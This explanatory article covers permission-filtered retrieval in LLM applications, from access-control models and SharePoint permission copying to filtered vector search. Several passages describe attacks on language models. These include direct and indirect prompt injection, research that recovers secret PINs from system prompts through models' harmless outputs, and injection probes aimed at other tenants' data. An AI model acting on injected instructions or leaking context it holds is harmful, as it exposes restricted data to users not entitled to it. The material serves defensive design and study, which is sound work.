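# Permission-filtered retrieval and system-prompt boundaries in LLM applications

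## What reaches the model and where access can be limited

Developers limit what an application built on a large language model (LLM) reveals to each user mainly through permission-filtered retrieval and system-prompt instructions. An LLM learns from a fixed body of text, which does not usually include a company's contracts, policies or payroll. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes such documents available by fetching the ones relevant to a question and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced RAG in 2020 to reduce invented answers and to let a model use newer information than its training text (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

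RAG also creates an access problem, because people write company documents for particular readers, while a company assistant may serve the whole staff. Permission-filtered retrieval gives the model only text that the user is allowed to read. In the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's messages, the developer can only ask the model to keep certain things private.

### One question, from sign-in to answer

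For example, a company's assistant might search 50,000 chunks, which are document passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An analyst in the sales department has permission to read 500 of them, or 1 percent. The other 49,500 include the chunks of a confidential document that lists each employee's pay and the raises planned for next year. The analyst asks the assistant how the company decides on raises.

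Much of the work happens before the user asks a question. Software first cuts the documents into chunks. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks blur the central point of a passage, while small ones break up its meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The embeddings are stored in a vector index, a data structure used to find the stored embeddings nearest to a new one.

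Signing in identifies the analyst to the application. The embedding model turns her question into an embedding, a list of numbers like those stored for the chunks, and the vector index returns the few chunks, perhaps ten, whose embeddings are nearest. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths, which approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction. Many systems then use another model to re-rank the chunks more finely.

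The application now joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the retrieved chunks and the new question into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same path into six stages: sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation and response delivery.

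In the basic version of this pipeline, the analyst's identity is not used after sign-in. The index ranks chunks only by similarity in meaning, so a question about raises may well return confidential pay documents ahead of the staff handbook. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) attribute part of the problem to vector databases, which arrived without the access controls that relational databases had developed over forty years, and several of which lacked even a login in early releases. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, adds that similarity search can surface material that the same user could never have opened in its source application.

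### Who may read what

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person may do. IEEE's *Authorization* explains that someone who has proved her identity can still be refused. The analyst can log in to the assistant with her password and still have no right to the pay document. The *authorization* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects".

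Someone has to record that decision in a form a computer can apply. A common form is the access control list (ACL), which lists the users and groups that may read a document. The pay document's ACL lists only the payroll group and the finance director, so the analyst, who is not in that group, cannot read it. NIST's *Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides* treats the ACL as a mechanism for carrying out a policy, and places access-control models between policy and mechanism. Three of these models recur in work on retrieval.

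Role-based access control assigns rights to job roles and then assigns people to those roles. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* gives the example of a data entry clerk in a shipping department, who receives a standard set of rights under an account that is still tied to the individual for auditing. In the example company here, anyone with the payroll officer role may read the pay document, but the sales analyst role does not grant that right.

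Attribute-based access control checks properties of the person, the item, the requested operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014). For example, a rule might let finance staff open the pay document only from a company laptop and only during the annual salary review.

Relationship-based access control grants access based on the user's relationship to an item or to the person it concerns. The head of sales may see the analyst's pay because the analyst reports to her, and she loses that right when the analyst no longer does. A general "manager" role alone would let every manager see every team's pay. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, therefore requires both a role condition and a relationship condition.

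### Six places to limit access

Security engineers separate the component that makes an access decision, which NIST calls the policy decision point, from the component that enforces it, the policy enforcement point. For the assistant, the decision is easy because the ACL already excludes the analyst, but choosing where in the pipeline to enforce it is harder.

| Point | What the control does | Does the model already have the text? | What the control relies on |
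|---|---|---|---|
| At indexing | Leaves the pay document out of the index altogether | No | Ordinary code |
| During search | Confines the search to the analyst's 500 chunks | No | Ordinary code |
| Before the context is built | Drops results the analyst may not read | No | Ordinary code, or a learned filter |
| By instruction | Asks the model, in the system prompt, to keep pay private | Yes | The model's behavior |
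| On the answer | Blocks or redacts pay data before the analyst sees it | Yes | Ordinary code, or a second model |
| On tool calls | Checks the analyst's rights before a query runs | No, if the check comes first | Ordinary code |

Excluding the pay document at indexing is the least selective control, because it hides the document from payroll officers too. Most companies will want the right people to be able to find it, so the indexing software has to store permissions with each chunk. The search can then apply them before ranking, or the application can discard forbidden results afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues rate discarding afterwards as the easiest to build and the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and a single faulty filter can let it reach the model.

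Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reach a similar view from a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. Of these, 26 chiefly measured whether a system keeps restricted documents from being fetched or used, and Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude from them that late checks carry far more risk than early ones. This evidence deserves some caution because 92 percent of the papers in the whole survey reported that their own defense improved protection, and the people who designed the defenses nearly always ran the tests.

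Tool calls bring text into the context by another route. A tool is a function the model can ask the application to run, such as a query to the payroll database, and its result is added to the context in the middle of a conversation. Even a flawless filter on the 50,000 chunks does not restrict that query. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with assistants that query business databases, therefore calls for separate checks on the person or entity in the question, on the business area and source, and on the individual fields that need masking. The analyst might ask for the department's headcount and salaries in one question but be allowed to see only the headcount. The checks should happen before the query runs. If a name is ambiguous, they should happen even earlier, before the assistant shows her a list of possible matches, because the list itself can reveal restricted information.

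The last column of the table shows the most important difference between these controls. When ordinary code compares the analyst's identity with an ACL, the same inputs give the same result every time, and an auditor can inspect the rule. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* never reads the text of the request, so the wording can't change the result. But this kind of code enforces permissions even when they are wrong. If someone has shared the pay document with all staff by mistake, the gate will let the analyst through every time.

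A model may follow an instruction in nearly every conversation and still depart from it under some phrasing nobody tried. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls) in company settings, shows how much can depend on the prompt. With a checklist of what to verify, every model scored between 97.2 and 100 percent on tasks where some information was off limits. The models could look up the deciding facts and apply the access rule correctly. Without the checklist, they often detected that a rule applied only after reading the restricted item. A developer can supply a checklist only for restrictions the developer has foreseen, and a check in the tool's own code works even if the model does not detect that a rule applies.

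### Why the context must count as disclosable

Developers sometimes want a model to use a text without revealing it. Xu and colleagues call such material protected knowledge, meaning content that may support an answer but that the system must not disclose beyond what a policy permits. For instance, the assistant might consult the pay document to tell the analyst whether raises are planned, without revealing the figures. But once the document is in the context, only the model's behavior and any check on the answer keep those figures from her.

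The model computes the probability of each next token from the entire context and the answer so far, P(next token | context, answer so far). No part of the context is excluded from this calculation. Training gives models a tendency to rank system instructions above other text, but that tendency operates within the same calculation.

Text that enters the context can also change what the model does. In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message alters the model's behavior or output in a way the developer did not intend. This puts at risk everything already in the context and anything the model's tools can fetch. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a retrieved document, an email or a web page. The person who wrote them does not need to use the assistant, and the user whose question fetched the content may not know they are there.

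OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and access keys out of the prompt and running authorization checks outside the model in a deterministic, auditable way. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its list of LLM application risks in August. Prompt injection kept first place, SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported, and the list now includes a category named hidden context exposure. According to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security-training company SecureFlag, this category replaces system prompt leakage and also covers retrieved text and tool descriptions, on the assumption that users can discover all of it.

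Two studies from 2026 suggest that the assumption is sound even when a model refuses every request for a secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and told the model not to reveal it. They then had the model produce lists of random numbers. The PIN slightly shifted the probabilities of the numbers. The researchers removed any list that contained the PIN or a near copy, and from about 20 lists they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly out of 10,000 possibilities. They needed the model's weights and a close idea of the prompt, which an outsider would lack for most commercial assistants. The effect vanished when the task left little room for variation.

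In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models in April 2026 without access to their weights. All eight refused every one of 160 direct requests for a secret number. A decoder trained on each model's harmless answers could still recover secrets from most of them. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.6, it recovered the full four-digit secret 82 percent of the time, while two models never leaked above chance at that length. These figures are a best case for the attacker, who is assumed to know the secret's length and to be able to study the same model beforehand.

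A pay document is mostly prose and tables, and the evidence for such content is weaker. Fairoze and colleagues tried to infer facts such as health conditions from an assistant's routine answers. Their classifier detected 14 percent of the true facts, with a false-positive rate of 2.4 percent. An AI judge that checked only for facts the answers stated or implied detected 8 percent.

Firmer instructions did not reliably reduce leakage. In the PIN experiments, warning the model of a leakage audit reduced how often a single list revealed which of five prompts was in use from 79 to 44 percent, still more than double the 20 percent expected by chance. In the commercial test, the share of digits recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 5 percent under a one-line instruction to 64 percent under a longer confidentiality policy. Fairoze and colleagues propose that a model told to protect a particular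 value steers its output away from that value, and that this avoidance leaves a trace. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried adding random noise to the model's choice of digits. The higher setting prevented exact recovery for all six PINs they tested, but made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting ordinary text. More broadly, they recommend keeping credentials and sensitive records out of any context that produces output for outsiders.

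## Copying document permissions into a search index

The search software can keep the pay document out of the analyst's context only if it has a record of who may read it. That record is usually stored in a separate system, where people wrote and shared the document, so someone has to copy it into the index alongside the text and keep the copy current.

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project for a customer that wanted briefings tailored to several groups of users. The briefings would draw on a large store of documents, many of them highly sensitive, in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files within an organization. A search index has no built-in way to interpret SharePoint permissions, so the project team wrote software that read each document and its access control list (ACL), worked out who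 could open the document, and saved the text and permissions together.

### From the source document to each chunk

The copying software itself needs access to the source. Microsoft warns against the common practice of giving it Sites.Read.All, which lets it read every SharePoint site in the organization. Anyone who took over the software could read all of them, including sites the assistant never searches. The team chose Sites.Selected, which grants nothing until an administrator adds a particular site. The choice matters even more for the ready-made SharePoint connector in Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, because reading permissions as well as text requires either Sites.Selected or Sites.FullControl.All, which gives full control of every site.

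The next step is to resolve inheritance. SharePoint permissions pass from a site to its libraries, then to folders and files, unless someone gives an item permissions of its own. The software needs the effective ACL, meaning the list that actually applies to the file:

effective ACL(item) = the item's own ACL, if it has one; otherwise effective ACL(parent)

If the pay document has no ACL of its own and sits in a folder open only to the payroll group and the finance director, it inherits the folder's ACL. The connector determines the inherited permissions when it indexes the file and stores them, including any mistakes in the originals.

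Permissions are harder to copy when an ACL refers to groups. The pay document's ACL lists the payroll group but not its members, and that group may contain another, such as payroll contractors. The software can expand the groups at indexing and store every member's name, or it can store the group's identifier and look up each user's groups when they search. Expansion makes matching simple, but the stored list does not reflect membership changes made after indexing.

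Looking up groups later works only if the lookup includes indirect membership. Otherwise, a contractor who may read the pay document through a nested group will not find it. Microsoft lists unexpanded groups as a cause of silent overexposure, but when an ACL only grants access, legitimate readers are more likely to see too little. Developers long had to handle this themselves. When Azure AI Search first previewed built-in ACL support in May 2025, the Microsoft employee gia_mondragon (2025) described teams writing their own code to resolve nested groups and changing it whenever someone's role changed.

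The project team used object IDs from Entra, Microsoft's directory of user accounts, as the stored identifiers. Unlike an email address, an object ID stays the same when a person changes name or the company changes its email domain. A company might also reassign an old email address to a new employee.

Finally, the software has to attach the list to every chunk, because the search returns chunks rather than whole documents. If it cuts the pay document into 40 chunks, all 40 need the same user and group identifiers. This step is easy to miss in Azure AI Search, because the usual setting that copies a document's ACL into the index has no effect when the index holds only chunks. The developer has to map the identifiers onto the chunks separately.

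### Matching chunks to the signed-in user

When the analyst asks her question, the application sends Azure AI Search two credentials, its own and hers. The service first checks that the application may search the index. Microsoft explains that the service then takes the analyst's object ID from her credential and requests her group memberships from the company directory. It builds a filter from the ID and memberships and adds it to the search.

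Let U(c) be the users listed on chunk c, G(c) the groups listed on it, and G(u) the groups to which user u belongs. The chunk is available to u if

u ∈ U(c) or G(u) ∩ G(c) ≠ ∅

A chunk matches if its list includes the user's ID or one of her groups. The analyst belongs to the sales group. The pay chunks list only the payroll group and the finance director's ID, so the search leaves them out.

The filter relies on the application to identify the user correctly. The AWS documentation page *Document-level access controls* warns that "ACL awareness is not authorization". Amazon's managed retrieval service copies ACLs from SharePoint at each crawl and checks the user's permissions at query time, but it does not authenticate anyone. If an application sends the finance director's identity with the analyst's question, the filter will apply the director's permissions and give the analyst documents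 the director is allowed to read.

### When permissions are missing

An empty permission field might mean that nobody may read the document, that everybody may, or that the copying software failed to read the access control list (ACL). The search software can't distinguish these cases, so it should deny access when the field is empty. If this wrongly hides a pay document from a payroll officer, the officer will complain and an administrator can repair the field. Wrongly showing the document to an analyst is harder to correct, because the analyst may never report it and the company can't undo the disclosure.

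Microsoft acknowledges that in two 2025 preview versions of Azure AI Search, a search with the application's own key and no user credential returned every document. An application that failed to pass on the user's identity could expose restricted text to anyone. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and such a search now returns only documents that are open to everyone. If the service can't complete the permission check, for instance because the directory is unavailable, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

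Omitting permission metadata from a chunk can have opposite effects within Azure AI Search. A chunk without ACL fields does not reach its intended readers, which is inconvenient but safe. Azure AI Search can also filter by sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that Microsoft's Purview software attaches to a document. Microsoft warns that if the developer doesn't copy the label onto a chunk, the search does not filter that chunk by label.

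Permission features that the connector can't copy also make the index too strict in some cases and too permissive in others. According to the June 2026 documentation, the connector did not support access for outside guests or links open to everyone in the organization, so some people would be unable to retrieve documents that they could open in SharePoint. It also ignored Information Management policies, which can restrict access, so the copied permissions could be more permissive than the originals. Users are unlikely to report this second kind of error.

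If the filter removes every result, the assistant should say that it found nothing. Glean, a company that sells workplace search, suggests that developers test this by asking for another team's compensation review. The application must reply that it has no information. Otherwise, the user might mistake a pay figure made up by the model for the company's real one.

### The options in Azure AI Search

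Azure AI Search has four documented ways to apply document permissions. In June 2026, only the first was generally available, meaning Microsoft supported it for ordinary production use.

| Option | How the search decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security filters | Compares text strings supplied by the application with strings in the index | Generally available |
| Azure storage permissions | Compares the signed-in user with ACLs or role assignments from Azure's file stores | Preview in June 2026 |
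| Purview sensitivity labels | Applies the company's label policies to the signed-in user | Preview in June 2026 |
| SharePoint ACLs | Compares the signed-in user with permissions copied from SharePoint | Generally available since November 2026 |

Microsoft announced the change in the last row on November 18, in *Foundry IQ SharePoint (indexed) knowledge source is now generally available* (2026). Foundry IQ is Microsoft's retrieval service for AI agents and runs on Azure AI Search. Six days later, Brady (2026) also listed the knowledge source as generally available in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*.

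Security filters suit companies with their own identity system, since they work with any source and any version of the service. But the search only compares strings, so the application has to supply the right ones, and its developers have to handle nested groups. The other options do that work but have some limits. For files in Azure's Blob Storage, the search can apply roles only to a whole container, not to single documents. If a SharePoint file has more than 1,000 permission entries, the search may not apply those beyond the limit.

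Microsoft also offers a remote knowledge source that searches SharePoint without copying its permissions. It sends the query to SharePoint, which applies its current rules and labels. Microsoft recommends this option for companies that need the full SharePoint permission model. The feature was still in preview in November, and it gives developers less control over how the text is prepared for search.

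### Authorization services and separate indexes

A company can also keep permissions in an authorization service, a program that other applications query to check whether a user may read an item. OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source examples. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) traces SpiceDB's design to Zanzibar, the system Google built to manage permissions across its products.

These services store relationships as small facts. For the pay document, one fact might be that the payroll group can view the salaries folder, and another that the pay document belongs to that folder. A rule lets anyone who can view a folder view its contents. To decide whether the analyst may read the document, the service looks for a chain of facts that connects her to it. The application can request a list of everything she may read and then search, or search first and then check each result.

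The service works out inheritance when a question is asked, so a single change to the folder's permissions immediately applies to every document in it. An index with copied permissions has to rewrite every chunk of those documents. The drawback of using the service is that every question also depends on it being fast and available.

The service's answer is only as current as the permission data it holds. If the application owns its documents, it can record each change in the service as it happens. OpenFGA notes that when the documents are in SharePoint or Google Drive, a company still has to synchronize their permissions into the service. If the last synchronization was yesterday, a live query still returns an answer based on yesterday's permissions.

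The third design uses separate indexes, for example one for payroll and another for general staff documents. The application decides which indexes a user may search, and those indexes contain only chunks the user may read. This works well for a few stable groups but becomes awkward when documents have mixed audiences, because a document for both payroll and legal needs a copy in each index or an index of its own. With 20 groups there are more than a million possible combinations of readers. A real company would use only a few of them, but individual exceptions quickly add more indexes. SharePoint's file-by-file permissions fit this design poorly.

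### A change of team at 9:00

Suppose a payroll officer moves to marketing at 9:00, and an administrator removes the officer from the payroll group. The same morning, the finance director leaves the post, and the administrator deletes the director's name from the pay document's own ACL. At 11:00, before the index next synchronizes at 17:00, the officer and the former director both ask the assistant about next year's raises.

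| Design | Payroll officer, removed from the group | Finance director, removed from the ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Group IDs on each chunk, membership looked up per question | Blocked | Gets the pay document until 17:00 |
| Groups expanded into user IDs on each chunk | Gets the pay document until 17:00 | Gets the pay document until 17:00 |
| Authorization service that the company updates directly | Blocked | Blocked |
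| Authorization service that copies SharePoint at 17:00 | Gets the pay document until 17:00 | Gets the pay document until 17:00 |
| Separate payroll index, membership looked up per question | Blocked | Gets the pay document until the index's own reader list changes |

The first row follows from the matching rule. The lists U(c) and G(c) date from the last synchronization, while G(u) dates from the lookup. The officer's removal changes G(u), and the director's removal changes U(c).

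Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether Azure AI Search would block the payroll officer that morning. Its page on queries describes looking up the user's group membership at search time, which should block the officer. Its overview page, however, lists group membership among the changes that take effect only after synchronization. The service also caches some permission data. A company that depends on same-day removal should test it with a real account.

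The 17:00 run picks up the finance director's removal because the pay document in this example has its own permissions. If the document had inherited its permissions and the administrator had removed the director from the folder instead, an ordinary run would have missed the change. Microsoft requires an explicit refresh after permission changes to a site, library or folder, and it repeated in its November announcement that such changes can need one. Until someone requested the refresh, the former director could still get at the document through the assistant, despite having lost access in SharePoint. This may well be the more common case, since SharePoint files inherit their permissions by default.

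An authorization service under the company's direct control avoids the wait. In Maheshwar's demonstration, a user named Kim could read two articles. When she asked how many paid holidays she had, the model answered 50. Maheshwar then deleted Kim's relationship to the holiday article, and the next lookup listed only the other article. When asked again, the model replied that its context did not specify any paid holidays. The demonstration had only one user and two articles, so it shows how revocation works but not how quickly it takes effect in a large company. Maheshwar also works for AuthZed, which develops SpiceDB.

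With one synchronization a day, a revoked permission can stay in the index for up to 24 hours, or 12 on average if changes are spread evenly over the day. To shorten this delay, Microsoft suggests synchronizing sensitive content more often and using webhooks, which are messages that SharePoint sends when something changes, to start an update immediately. The customer in Microsoft's project accepted a bounded delay. A company could also search with the copied permissions, then check the final ten or so chunks against the source's current permissions before the model receives them. That adds a few live checks per question instead of thousands.

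### One database instead of several

Many companies keep embeddings in a vector database and permissions in a relational one, so the two can also get out of sync inside the retrieval system. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, propose storing text, embeddings and permissions in a single relational database, PostgreSQL. One query can then select the permitted rows and rank them by similarity. One transaction can update a document, its embedding and its permissions, so that either all the changes take effect or none do.

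They tested the idea on 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants (customers or teams that share a system but not their data). They ran each type of query 200 times on the single database and on a stack of separate stores. They also ran 1,000 queries to test for leakage between tenants.

| Measure | Separate stores | Single database |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, similarity only | 0.92 ms | 0.91 ms |
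| Median time, with a date filter | 9.63 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Median time, with tenant and category filters | 1.77 ms | 0.46 ms |
| Median time, all conditions together | 0.43 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Synchronization gap | 3.54 ms | 0 ms |
| Queries that leaked another tenant's data | 0.2% | 0% |

The leakage result is the most relevant to permissions but the hardest to generalize. The application's filter leaked on 0.2 percent of queries because Budigi and Sirigiri simulated bugs in it, so the rate reflects the bugs they chose and not how often real systems leak. The zero leakage rate depends on the database applying the access rule to every query. In their sample query, the tenant and permission conditions are part of the query text, so a developer could leave them out. PostgreSQL's row-level security would guard against that by attaching the rule to the table itself.

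Budigi and Sirigiri also simulated the separate stores, using separate PostgreSQL tables and merging the results in application code rather than running a specialized vector database. They argue that the extra round trips would slow down any divided system, which is plausible, but a real product could be faster or slower than their simulation. In their figures, the single database was about 13 times faster with a date filter but less than twice as fast with all the conditions together, although they expect its advantage to grow as queries gain conditions.

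The synchronization gap of 3.54 milliseconds is also the average write time on the separate stores, so it may measure write speed more than how long users could see old data. Either way, it is much shorter than the eight hours in the example above. A single database would close that longer gap only if the company also managed its permissions there. If the permissions came from SharePoint, the former finance director could still read the pay document until 17:00.

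An independent comparison with a real vector database would carry more weight than a test chosen by the people who proposed the design. Budigi and Sirigiri acknowledge that 50,000 documents is far below the scale of a large enterprise. For collections of hundreds of millions, they recommend keeping roughly the last 90 days of documents in PostgreSQL and moving older ones to a specialized vector database. For the older documents, this would again require synchronizing permissions between two stores.

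## Applying permissions during search

Attaching a list of readers to every chunk does not change how the index ranks them, so the pay document still comes first for the analyst's question about raises. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define what a safe search should return as a set with two conditions:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the whole collection, d is one document in it, q is the question, u is the user and θ is a relevance threshold. P is the access policy, which returns permit or deny. A stricter threshold can't replace the policy, because raising θ would remove the staff handbook, which the user may read, before the restricted pay document, which scores higher. Keyword search doesn't check permissions either, because it also ranks text only by how well it matches the question.

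*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) places authorization at the point where the application chooses text for the context. But Arceo and Narsing's condition describes only the result, so a system can meet it by checking permissions before, during or after ranking. The order affects how many useful chunks the search finds, how long it takes and how much forbidden text passes through the software.

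### Where the filter can go

With pre-filtering, the application works out what the analyst may read, and the search ranks only those chunks. In the version that OpenFGA describes, the application passes the search a list of permitted documents. This list is short for an analyst with 500 readable chunks but unwieldy for an executive who can open tens of thousands of documents, in which case a condition such as "readable by the sales group" is easier to handle. Either way, the vector store has to apply the restriction itself, which database engineers call predicate pushdown. Arceo and Narsing recommend stores that can do this and give pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus as examples.

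A store can also filter while it searches. It moves through the index as usual but counts a chunk as a result only if the analyst may read it. It stops when it has enough results or reaches a search limit. If readable chunks are rare, it may well reach the limit before it finds enough.

Post-filtering runs the search unchanged, then checks permissions on the results. The store returns, say, the 25 nearest chunks from the whole collection, and the application drops those the analyst isn't allowed to read. According to OpenFGA, this is the most common approach and works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates. Post-filtering works with any vector store, and the application can send all 25 permission checks in one request.

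Separate indexes need no filter at this stage, because the analyst's search covers only indexes she may read in full.

These methods can be combined. Arceo and Narsing's software checks whether the user may search a store, then filters the individual chunks after the search. It applies this filter even when the store has already applied its own.

### How many candidates post-filtering needs

Post-filtering can keep forbidden text from the model but still miss text the user is allowed to see. Recall measures this failure as the share of results the search found out of those it should have found.

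Let p be the share of chunks the user may read and n the number of candidates the search returns. If permission has nothing to do with relevance, then

expected readable candidates = n × p

chance of no readable candidate = (1 − p)ⁿ

The analyst is allowed to read 500 of 50,000 chunks, so p is 0.01. Suppose the assistant wants five chunks and fetches 25 candidates to allow for those the permission filter removes. On average, only 0.25 of the candidates are readable, and the chance that none of them are readable is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent. Average recall is 0.25 out of five, or 5 percent.

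If the user can read 1 percent of the chunks, the search has to fetch 5 / 0.01 = 500 candidates to find five readable ones on average. It would still find fewer than five about 44 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding at least five requires a little over 900 candidates.

Collection size does not appear in these formulas. A user who is allowed to read a third of the chunks can expect about eight readable ones among 25 candidates, whether the collection holds a thousand chunks or a million. Post-filtering therefore suits users with broad access but works badly for those with narrow access.

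Assuming that permission is unrelated to relevance often overestimates how many of the candidates a user may read. Companies restrict documents because of their subject, so a search on a sensitive subject tends to return restricted chunks. If the pay document has 40 chunks and all of them rank above the handbook, the 25 candidates will contain nothing the analyst may read. She would then get no answer about raises, although the handbook explains how the company decides on them.

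### Why filtering disturbs a graph index

Filtering during the search avoids a fixed number of candidates, but it interferes with how many vector indexes work. Comparing a question with every embedding in a large collection would be slow, so these indexes compare it with only some of them. One widely used type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its near neighbors.

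*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes the search in two stages. The graph has several layers, with a few long-range links at the top and many short ones at the bottom. In the first stage, the search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to the neighbor closest to the question, and descends a layer when it can get no closer. In the second stage, on the bottom layer, it keeps a queue of the best candidates so far and repeatedly examines their neighbors. The queue's length, called efs, is typically five to ten times the number of results wanted. A longer queue finds more of the true nearest neighbors but takes more time.

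The links between chunks don't depend on who can read them, so the shortest route to a handbook chunk about raises may pass through several chunks of the pay document. If the search skips forbidden chunks, it can miss the handbook chunk. If it passes through them and discards them later, they fill the queue and displace readable ones.

Han and colleagues measure this crowding with an inflation factor, λ. For a role r and an index,

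λ = ⌈chunks in the index / chunks in the index that r may read⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For the analyst, λ is 50,000 / 500 = 100. To preserve recall, the search has to multiply both the number of results and the queue length by λ, so a request for ten chunks becomes one for 1,000, and a queue of 100 becomes one of 10,000. The reasoning is the same as for post-filtering, since λ is roughly 1 / p.

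Han and colleagues also fitted a formula for search time to measurements on their own machine, using embeddings of 128 numbers:

cost = 0.0821 log₂(index size) + 0.1159 efs + 2.3110

The result depends heavily on queue length and hardly at all on index size. For an index of 50,000 chunks, the formula gives about 15 with a queue of 100 and about 1,163 with a queue of 10,000, 77 times as much. The line may not hold exactly for such a long queue, but searching everyone's documents would clearly be much less efficient for the analyst.

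For a user who is permitted to read only 500 chunks, searching without an index may be best. Comparing the question directly with each chunk takes 500 comparisons and misses nothing, while an ordinary graph search with a queue of 100 and 16 links per chunk looks up as many as 1,600 neighbors. Han and colleagues found that a direct scan was faster than HNSW graph search until a group reached roughly 2,600 to 3,000 items. A store that supports pre-filtering can therefore scan when few chunks are permitted and use the graph when many are.

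### Indexes built around permissions

Users with access to tens of thousands of chunks need an index. Building one for each role keeps forbidden chunks out of the search, but it duplicates chunks that roles share. If 20 departments share a handbook of 300 chunks, and each of the other 49,700 chunks belongs to one department, 20 separate indexes would hold 49,700 + 20 × 300 = 55,700 chunks.

Han and colleagues define storage amplification as the ratio of stored items to original items. It is 1.11 in this example, but it rises quickly when roles overlap more. In their three test collections, a separate index for each role would have stored between 5.3 and 15.1 times the original data. They compare this with query amplification, the average work a query takes divided by the work it would take on an index that holds only permitted items. One shared index has the lowest storage amplification and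 the highest query amplification, and separate indexes reverse this.

Their own method, VEDA, looks for a layout between these extremes. It first divides the data into blocks whose items all have the same readers. For example, one block might be open only to payroll and another to both payroll and finance. VEDA can copy the shared block into payroll's index. This takes extra storage, but every role can then read everything in the index it searches. VEDA can also merge the two blocks into one index, which needs no extra storage but requires a finance user's search to filter out the payroll-only items. It makes the most useful copies that fit within a fixed storage limit, then merges blocks where this reduces the average work per search. It scans groups that are too small to be worth indexing.

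At search time, VEDA first searches the groups the user may read in full. For a ten-result query, the distance of the tenth-best result becomes the cutoff. VEDA then searches the mixed indexes with a queue of normal length and extends the queue only if an index might still contain a closer result. In tests, it avoided the longer search on at least 68 percent of its visits to mixed indexes.

| Method | How it handles permissions | Result in the tests by Han and colleagues |
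|---|---|---|
| Filtered-DiskANN | Adds links to a single graph so that the search stays near items with the right label | Compared by design only |
| ACORN | Lengthens each item's list of neighbors so that permitted items stay connected | Recall below 0.40 for the light version and 0.94 to 0.97 for the full one |
| SIEVE | Builds extra indexes for filters that were common in past queries | Recall of at least 0.99, with VEDA 2.2 to 5.6 times faster |
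| HoneyBee | Divides the data by role within a storage budget | Recall of 0.90 to 0.93 for queries outside the user's data, with VEDA 8.7 to 42.6 times faster |
| VEDA | Copies and merges blocks that have the same readers | Recall of at least 0.99 |

The recall figures come from a collection of one million image embeddings. The speed ranges cover that collection and two others, one of text and one of Amazon book reviews, with storage limited to 1.1 times the original. HoneyBee's weaker recall matters to the analyst because her question about raises resembles a query "outside the user's data", since the nearest material is forbidden.

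VEDA's designers ran these tests on one computer, with 100 queries per workload and generated permissions. They also capped the length of ACORN's neighbor lists, because the narrowest roles would otherwise have required lists thousands of times longer than normal. VEDA's advantage largely disappeared for users who held several roles and could read most of the data. Han and colleagues recommend one shared index with a filter when a user can read more than 80 percent of the collection.

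VEDA's index layout depends on permissions, so it may need to be redone when they change. VEDA took between 77 and 1,339 seconds to divide the million items, while a variant called EffVEDA took between 2 and 4 seconds, with similar search speed. With EffVEDA, the company could redo the division often, but it would still have to rebuild the affected indexes.

### Leakage with and without a filter

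Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat measured what a filter prevents. They created three tenants, for finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They ran 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's material. They repeated the test with the filter on and off, and with either the user's software or the server managing the sequence of searches and model calls.

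Between 98 and 100 percent of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk without the filter, and none did with it. The server arrangement did not affect this result, though it matters when a user's software might skip the filter.

Arceo and Narsing also ran 90 probes containing prompt injections. Without the filter, 80 percent of these retrieved another tenant's data in one arrangement and 62 percent in the other. They attribute these retrievals to ordinary relevance ranking, so the injected instructions may have contributed nothing. With the filter on, all 90 failed. The filter compares the user's attributes with the document's and does not use the wording of the question.

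The protected search took about 19 milliseconds longer. Confirming the user's identity with a separate server added about 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store added about 5, and evaluating the policy added less than one. The model needed three to seven seconds to answer, so users would be unlikely to notice the extra time.

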